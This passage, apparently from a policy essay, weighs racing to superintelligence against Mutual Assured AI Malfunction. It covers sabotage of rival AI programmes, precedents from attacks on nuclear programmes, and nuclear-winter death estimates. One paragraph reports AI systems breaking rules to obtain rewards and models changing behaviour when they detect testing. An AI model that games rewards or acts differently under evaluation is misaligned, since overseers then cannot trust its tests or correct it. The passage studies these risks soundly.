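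Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares about alignment, though that could change under another president.

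Supporters of racing usually reply that restraint would fail if only one side showed it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a moratorium in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the same paper's model, under some conditions, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it, which partly supports this argument. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that two states should race if each could check what the other was doing.

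Racers can also reject the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A government might want to stay ahead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons, and Katzke and Futerman agree that it can do so without racing to superintelligence. But if winning would bring a smaller advantage, the government has less reason to take risks to win.

### How likely misalignment is

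There is no agreed estimate of how likely a superintelligence built in the next few years is to be misaligned. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from a few percent to near certainty, partly because forecasters were answering different questions.

The most widely used source is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to some catastrophic outcome. In their own model, Roussel and colleagues use 15% as the risk of racing. Rendall and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 40% of researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

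The AI Futures Project's 75% is much higher, but it assumes that companies go through an intelligence explosion at full speed. A general forecast of extinction also has to account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence or that it arrives slowly. Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and also runs the model with 25%, though none of these figures is based on experience with a superintelligence.

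Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would almost certainly lead to disaster. Developers reward an AI for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of those goals would allow people to survive if something far more intelligent than humans pursued them. They also believe, as Yudkowsky wrote in TIME, that nobody would get a second attempt.

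Some recent evidence fits the first part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly broke rules to obtain rewards, citing reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. This shows that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want, but the claim of near certainty also requires that the goals it does produce would almost always be fatal to humans, which this evidence doesn't show.

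The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people are unlikely to give an AI great power before it has proved reliable in less important work, so developers would find many faults while they could still fix them. Monitoring an AI and limiting what it can access could also prevent harm even if its goals were wrong. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. Without one, developers would have more time for this kind of trial and error.

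Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why a superintelligence might not work out what is right and do it. Philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and an AI might understand morality without caring about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing, but it depends on trials that reveal how an AI will behave later. Those trials are less useful if the AI detects it is being tested. They also take time, and governments in a race would be tempted to cut them short.

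Disagreement about the danger can itself cause a race. Suppose one government in the RAND example thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30. The first will accelerate regardless of what its rival does. The second would prefer that both were careful, but if it knows what the first government believes, it will accelerate too.

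## Whether an attack could stop a rival's AI programme

An attack on a rival's AI programme is worth considering only if it would delay the rival long enough to matter. In the opening case, the rival is one year from AGI and the government's own programme is two years away. If an attack delayed the rival by six months, the rival would still finish six months ahead. To finish first, the government would have to delay the rival by more than a year while protecting its own programme from the rival's response. A shorter delay could still be enough for the extinction argument, provided the government also stopped building AGI.

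### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for using such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff between two states each able to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

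*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it, so states will sabotage any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". If every state expects this, none should make such a bid.

The clearest trigger for an attack is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. A data centre that only runs chatbots for consumers should not be a target.

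The responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that escalates slowly gives its rival a chance to back down at each step, and may find that a mild response is enough.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rough version of this to arise by itself, but think states would have to work to keep it stable. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They say states would also need ways to check on each other's projects, such as inspections, and should avoid fortifying their own so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to rush to superintelligence.

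Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM calls for sabotage while a rival is still building its AI, whereas under MAD a state retaliates only after a nuclear attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage preemption, although it would be a preventive attack.

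*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not strike back. If that is right, any penalty has to come before the race is over, which is the reason for acting so early.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis analyses the proposal using the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial persuades a state that its project will fail, while punishment threatens to hurt the state even if the project succeeds. The lower steps of the ladder work by denial and the highest by punishment.

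*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), identified a weakness in denial. A state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would from the sabotage, so it might as well carry on.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, finishing the project costs 5, and giving up is worth nothing. The state should continue unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of stopping the project. If the attacker would also do other damage worth 20, the threshold falls to 75%. This added punishment therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also brings the two states closer to war.

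Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less dangerous research methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify each other's conduct. This modest aim may be achievable, but a few years' delay would justify less risk of war than a permanent halt would.

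### Knowing when to attack

To carry out the threat, a government has to recognise a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

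The opposite mistake is also possible. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real attempts are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the rival is rushing to build superintelligence. The government's spies detect 90% of real attempts and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Then about two out of three alarms would be false. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each state attacks first because it expects the other to attack on suspicion.

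Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they think inspections would let each side see more. They are probably right that MAIM did not create the visibility problem, but a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre still has to solve it.

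Inspections may also be hard to get. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail, which states have good reasons to resist.

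Spying requires the rival to have only moderate security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the main AGI projects would need enough security to keep their technology away from criminals and terrorists, but not enough to stop rival governments from watching and sabotaging them. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, but few governments would accept that advice.

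Another problem is that AI development has no single event, like a missile launch, that clearly calls for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the problem to slicing a salami. If a country gets slightly closer to superintelligence each month, its rival can never point to the step that justifies war. Abecassis adds that a company may improve a model's ability to do AI research just by making it better at programming. Developers often can't predict how capable their next model will be, and a model can improve considerably after its main training.

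Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable threshold, although they agree that "AGI" would be too vague. They also think vague threats can work. No rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never said exactly how much damage would lead to a nuclear response. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that none would be.

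These examples are less helpful than they look because a power grid failure or an aircraft crossing a border is obvious and out of the ordinary, whereas AI companies routinely automate more of their own research every few months. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is a real change, but nobody could say exactly when it should have alarmed Beijing. Fully autonomous research would be a clearer threshold, but by then the attacker might have very little time left. A government that wanted more time would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

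RAND's Michael Mazarr thinks there may be no right moment to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through "a thousand incremental steps", with some abilities far ahead of others. Such gradual progress would make a sudden bid for world domination less likely, but it would also leave a nervous government without a clear point at which to stop worrying.

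### What would survive an attack

An AI programme consists largely of software and knowledge, which can survive an attack on its buildings because developers keep copies of their models and researchers remember what they have learned. Abecassis has seen American and Chinese players regularly sabotage each other's programmes in simulated crises. The sabotage slowed the programmes, but espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes did not stop AI development in any of the games he had seen. He admits that the sample is small, and the results of a game depend partly on its designers' beliefs.

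Abecassis also mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It was one of the most successful sabotage operations of its kind, yet it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. This is their best argument, because a surviving copy of a model, like a stolen one, has limited use without enough chips.

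The argument also applies more strongly to China than to the United States, because China has fewer chips and would struggle to replace them. But most writers on MAIM assume that the United States leads and China does the sabotage, which would make the target the country best able to rebuild.

A state that expected an attack could also spread its computing over many sites or protect it. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers are learning to train models across several locations, and that a determined military project might go underground. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that even today's industry is vulnerable enough for an attack to stop it. Mazarr later restated their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

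Hendrycks and Khoja believe that protecting an AI project would take a lot of time and money that the state could otherwise spend on research. They want governments to agree not to fortify their projects too heavily. But a state that felt threatened would have an obvious reason to fortify its projects heavily. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict.

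If a state protected its programme against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that MAIM would then be dangerously unstable.

### Whether the victim would retaliate

Fear of retaliation might also prevent an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. They think a missile strike on a data centre would be even riskier, and that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could make those leaders more hesitant to attack by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

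Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation and can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They also expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand what superintelligence could do.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply explains how sabotage might deter a developer, but the objection is about what might deter the saboteur. They cite American policy on cyberattacks as evidence that vague threats work, while Wildeford and Delaney cite it as evidence that attacking an American AI project would be very dangerous.

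Anonymous sabotage might reduce the risk of retaliation, but it would be a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival won't learn this if it mistakes the sabotage for an accident. The attacker also may not stay anonymous, because a rival that recognises the attack would suspect only a few countries.

### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

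Attacks on nuclear programmes offer some evidence about how long force can delay a rival's programme. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. It is hard to determine how much the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb, because historians disagree about how useful the reactor would have been for making one.

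The attack appears to have made Iraq more determined to get a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's earlier efforts had been hesitant, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. The new programme enriched uranium instead of producing plutonium in a reactor, and outsiders knew little about it. Iraq was getting close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Defenders of the Israeli attack can reply that Iraq entered that war without nuclear weapons.

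Israel's 2007 attack in Syria is the clearest success. On 6 September, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later described as very likely a nuclear reactor. American officials said that North Korea had helped to build it and that it was nearly complete. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and is not known to have tried to replace it. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult.

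Syria had put most of its effort into one building, depended on foreign help, and was much weaker than Israel. None of this would be true of a leading American or Chinese AI programme facing an open strike. Israel also did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad to avoid retaliating. Silence might have some of the same effect after a strike on an AI programme.

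Iran is a better comparison, because it had several sites and many trained scientists. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities during a 12-day campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the IAEA but has never let the agency inspect.

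The respite lasted about eight months. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that attackers hit nuclear facilities again. President Trump said that a main reason for the war was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear bomb.

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme are hard to reconcile. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) put it at three to five years. Ephraim Asculai, interviewed for *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), also thought it was significant. But *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026), a New York Times report, cited officials and experts who said the war may have slowed the programme without stopping it. Iran seemed to have kept enough highly enriched uranium for nine or ten bombs, which it could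 produce within a few weeks of further processing.

Part of the disagreement is about what the attacks delayed. Rebuilding the enrichment plants could take years, but Iran could finish enriching an existing stockpile much sooner if it still has somewhere to do it. Former security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) said that Iran had also kept advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild.

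The attacks also made it harder to know what nuclear material Iran has. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the first campaign began. In September 2026, the agency could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In November, the United States and three European governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites, and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

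It is too early to know whether the attacks strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb. Iran may be keeping inspectors out to hide weapons work, or because access is one of the few things it can trade in peace talks. Suspicions remain about other sites, including Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

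The same could happen after an attack on an AI programme. The most portable and valuable part of Iran's programme, its uranium, seems to have survived, and an AI model is far easier to copy and move than half a tonne of uranium. The victim would also have good reason to hide what it built next. An attacker might therefore delay its rival by a year but lose most of its knowledge of the rival's progress, which would make its next decision even harder.

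Hendrycks and Khoja chose Iran as their comparison in September 2025, before the second war against it. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in either war, and its attackers could strike again when they thought the first war had not done enough. An attacker couldn't count on being able to attack China or the United States a second time.

### The data centres in the Gulf

The first prominent attack on large commercial data centres also came during the war with Iran. The day after the United States and Israel began their strikes, Iran sent drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf, damaging several Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing company. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) describes American-owned data centres in the Gulf as some of the region's newest high-value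 targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American armed forces.

The damage lasted much longer than the attack. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain data centres or one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, and that some customers had permanently lost data. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that spreading data over several sites in the same region gives limited protection, since one campaign can hit them all.

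This evidence partly supports both sides of the debate about MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that data centres are vulnerable, since drones put some out of use for more than six months. But the customers' experience supports Wildeford and Delaney's prediction that work would move elsewhere. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, so the loss of a few sites in the Gulf hardly affected its total capacity.

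The strikes may have had more effect on future plans. OpenAI had agreed to take space in an enormous data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it hadn't signed a lease and the deal seemed to have stalled. Fear of another attack could slow construction in an exposed region, although companies can build somewhere safer instead.

The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether an attack could stop an AGI project, because the damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services and Iran was not trying to halt the training of a particular model. A government running a national AGI programme would probably defend it better and keep copies of everything important. The strikes are also weak evidence about how a nuclear power would react to an attack on its own territory, because the data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons and the United States was already at war with Iran.

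### How a limited strike could lead to nuclear war

A strike on a nuclear power's data centres could remain limited if both governments wanted it to. Several things would make that difficult.

The first attack might delay the rival by only a few months, and the attacker would have to accept that result, strike again or escalate. Abecassis expects that sabotage alone would be too weak to deter a state with so much to gain. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, with a much higher risk of losing control of the conflict.

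The victim might also misjudge the attacker's aims. Delaney thinks a strike might look more serious than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is closely connected to a country's economy and armed forces. Officials watching approaching missiles couldn't be sure that the missiles were aimed only at data centres or that the warheads were conventional. The same doubt about warheads would apply to the reply Hu Xijin proposed. If the attack also interrupted military communications, the victim might fear that a larger strike was coming.

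The beliefs that led to the attack would make the fighting harder to stop. An attacker that believes a rival's superintelligence would end its independence has a reason to keep fighting despite heavy losses. If the victim believes the same about the attacker's programme, it has a reason to hold out too. Either side might also threaten to use its nuclear weapons before they lost their value.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that governments in this position would watch each other with near paranoia, in what Mazarr quotes as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' work. The danger would be greater during an existing war, such as one between the United States and China over Taiwan, because attacks on data centres would seem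 less extraordinary and both sides would already have forces on alert.

Leaders would also have reason for restraint, because a nuclear exchange could destroy their own country. An attacker could keep quiet about a small act of sabotage to give the victim an excuse not to respond. Nuclear powers have fought each other without using nuclear weapons, as China and the Soviet Union did on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan did in 1999, 2019 and 2025.

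Four cases are too few to give a reliable probability. Even if each had had a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance that none of them did. None of the four conflicts was about a technology that either government expected to make its opponent all-powerful.

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. If each estimate were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39%. These are one informed researcher's judgements about whether MAIM would work, and they don't cover whether it would end in nuclear war.

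A rough calculation for nuclear war is even less certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the victim of a strike retaliates with force, a 50% chance that the attacker then escalates, and a 10% chance that the fighting becomes nuclear. The overall risk of nuclear war is then 2.5%, but it rises to about 19% if the three figures are 80%, 80% and 30%. A government can't determine from the historical record which set is closer to the truth, and the answer would depend on the kind of strike and on who was in charge at the time. Even 2.5% is more than the attacker could accept in the earlier example of preventive war.

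## Nuclear war compared with human extinction

The two states in the earlier example were fighting over a prize that one could take from the other. People who make the extinction argument would accept a greater risk of nuclear war because they consider extinction far worse than a war that leaves survivors.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for this ranking comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the reverse.

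His reason was that survivors could have descendants. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. One percent of today's population is about 83 million people, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago. If the survivors could rebuild civilisation, almost all of human history might still lie ahead.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of all future happy lives. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about total happiness would regret the loss of future achievements.

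*A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco on how many future lives extinction would prevent. They estimated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, as a successful species typically does, about a quadrillion people would live in total. They assumed that a nuclear war would directly kill about a billion people, so they called extinction about a million times worse than the war's direct effects. If the war killed five billion, extinction would still be 200,000 times worse.

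Some reasons for fearing extinction don't involve counting future people. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a view on which humanity is worth conserving because it already exists and is valuable, much as people want to preserve an old forest or a language. On this view, extinction is a special loss even if the future would have been short.

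Most people don't share Parfit's ranking at first. The British Psychological Society describes a survey in which researchers gave members of the British public a version of his cases in which the catastrophe killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80% to 100% was larger than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. More people agreed with Parfit in groups asked to think about the long-term consequences, or to assume that survivors would have a very good future. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen after the catastrophe.

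### Reasons to reject the comparison

The main objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, gives the example of a third child Roberts could have had but didn't. It is hard to say this child is worse off, because the child doesn't exist. If only harm to actual people counts, the same is true of a quadrillion people who never exist.

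On that view, Parfit's ranking is the wrong way round. A war that killed 99% of people today would cause about 8.2 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add only 83 million. Extinction would still be worse than any war with survivors, but not thousands of times worse. It would be only 1.25 times as bad as a war that killed 80% of the world's population.

Antinatalists go further and think it is wrong to bring anyone into existence. As Roberts describes their position, humanity would be obliged to choose extinction even if future people would have been happy and harmed nobody. Few people accept this view, which would also remove the main reason for fighting a war to prevent extinction.

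Parfit argued that the view that only harm to particular people counts has trouble with ordinary decisions about the future. Suppose a government adopts a risky energy policy that causes a disaster several centuries later. The policy also changes how people live, and therefore who meets whom and which children they have. The people who die in the disaster would never have existed under a different policy, so the policy has not made them worse off. Most of us still think there is something wrong with the policy. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem, and concluded that a theory about future generations must be about how many people live and how good their lives are.

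But Parfit admitted that he had not found an acceptable theory of this kind. Adding up happiness implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of very happy people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and wanted to avoid it. His ranking of the three outcomes is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a complete theory.

Someone can also care about future generations but doubt that there will be very many of them. David Thorstad has argued that pessimism about the risk of extinction makes the future less valuable to protect. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about ten more centuries. At Sagan and Turco's rate of 10 billion people per century, that makes 100 billion future people, or 20 times as many as would die in a war that killed five billion. That ratio is large but far below 200,000. To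 get the larger figure, one has to believe that the danger is high now and will later become very low.

Almost everyone can agree that human extinction would be worse than a nuclear war, but only people who give great weight to a long future can say that it would be thousands of times worse, and therefore that a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh a likely war.

### How many people a nuclear war could kill

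Blast, fire and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, but famine may be the greater danger. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and cool the whole planet.

Lili Xia and colleagues published the most widely cited estimates of such a famine in 2022. They combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to work out how much food each country would have in the second year after a war. The table shows their results, with soot in teragrams (millions of tonnes).

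| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
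| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last row describes a war in which nuclear weapons hit the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. That war would cool the air over the world's farmland by as much as 14.8°C and cut the calories from major crops by about 90% in the third and fourth years afterwards.

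The study used a world population of 6.7 billion, so the largest war would leave about 80% of people without food. This matches the proportion in the British survey but is well short of Parfit's 99%. More than a billion people would have enough to eat, many of them in countries such as Australia, where wheat harvests would fall much less than elsewhere.

These figures depend heavily on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people, and that each country would feed only as many people as it could keep alive. If people instead shared food equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the crops now used as feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. Such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the calculation shows that much of the famine would come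 from how countries distributed food.

Farmers could also switch to hardier crops, and factories might produce food from wood or natural gas. The study left out these adaptations, as well as problems that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to the ozone layer.

A nuclear war could severely damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which a war that produced 150 Tg of soot destroyed up to about 75% of the world's ozone. The soot would at first shade the ground from the extra ultraviolet light. As it cleared, people who had survived years of cold and darkness would be exposed to dangerous sunlight.

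### The dispute over soot

Other scientists expect much less cooling. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia and colleagues with a team led by Jon Reisner, which predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely. If almost no soot reached the stratosphere, the largest war in the table would still kill 360 million people directly, and many more would die as hospitals, trade and transport failed. But the death toll could be several billion lower.

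Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, including Reisner's laboratory, Los Alamos, have usually been more doubtful. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, but accepts that the uncertainties they point to are real. An institution's interests are a reason to check its work carefully, but they aren't evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce.

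The American government's most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how much rising soot would be washed out by rain. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. According to Ross's summary of the research, scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there.

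The National Academies also suggested that states would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the largest in Xia and colleagues' study, and its next largest has 400. A war between the United States and China over AI might be closer to the 400-warhead scenario, because China has far fewer warheads than Russia, but it could grow if Russia joined.

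A better estimate may come soon. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) noted in November that a United Nations scientific panel was still updating the evidence, and Ross expects the panel's report in 2027.

Most victims of a large famine would have no part in the quarrel over AGI. The seven countries attacked in the 150 Tg scenario had about 2.1 billion people in 2010. Even if everyone in them starved, more than 3 billion of the deaths would be elsewhere. McMahan (1986) similarly argued that the Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red or dead" was too narrow, because it left out people in other countries and future generations.

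The famine could also reach a country that won the war. Ross describes the idea of "self-assured destruction", in which even a first strike that prevented retaliation could ruin the attacker by changing the climate. In Xia and colleagues' 47 Tg scenario, no bombs fall on the United States or China, but each loses about four-fifths of its food supply if trade stops.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

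Parfit's ranking matters most if a nuclear war would leave humanity able to recover. Most researchers think it would leave survivors. *Extinction of the human species* describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly. A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet was more cautious in October 2026. It listed the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine as the only two threats with "extinction potential" this century, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026).

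The commission gave both a low probability. It had no historical record to work from, so it relied on experts and on "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction (Anderson 2026, *Is The World Ending?*). Its figures came from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2050 at about 0.01%.

That figure accounts for the chance that no nuclear war happens. If the forecasters thought a major war had a 10% chance of happening by 2050, their estimate would imply about a 0.1% chance of extinction if one happened. Some people have calculated far lower odds, but those odds are only as reliable as the models used to calculate them. If there is even a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10,000.

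Luisa Rodriguez (2020), a researcher who has studied civilisational collapse, thought a collapse was fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity would go extinct only if all of them failed. They could also use leftover food, fuel and tools while they relearned how to farm. But few people today know how to live without modern supplies, and those who had to learn during a nuclear winter would have little time and poor harvests.

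Rebuilding an industrial society would be harder than surviving. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible, none of which their ancestors had. But people have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Some countries might start recovering with much more intact than others. If Australia and New Zealand kept their governments and universities, they would not need to reinvent much, although they might have to cope with large numbers of refugees and do without imported machines.

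A rebuilt society might also have different values, and the philosophers Nick Beckstead (2015) and William MacAskill (2025) think they would probably be worse. A war could destroy many of today's democracies. MacAskill thinks the world is unusually democratic at present, so democracy might not become as widespread a second time. He also thinks that people who had lived through a catastrophe would be less trusting and less open-minded about morality.

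There is some reason to think democracy would survive a nuclear war or return after one. Several of the places likely to fare best in a nuclear winter are democracies. Democracy also seems to have arisen independently more than once, in ancient Greece and India and among the Iroquois and the Tlaxcalans of Mexico, and industrial growth might encourage it again. But a handful of cases over several thousand years is weak evidence. A greater worry is that the survivors might build AGI before their politics recovered from the war, which could make bad values permanent.

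### If a war only postponed AGI

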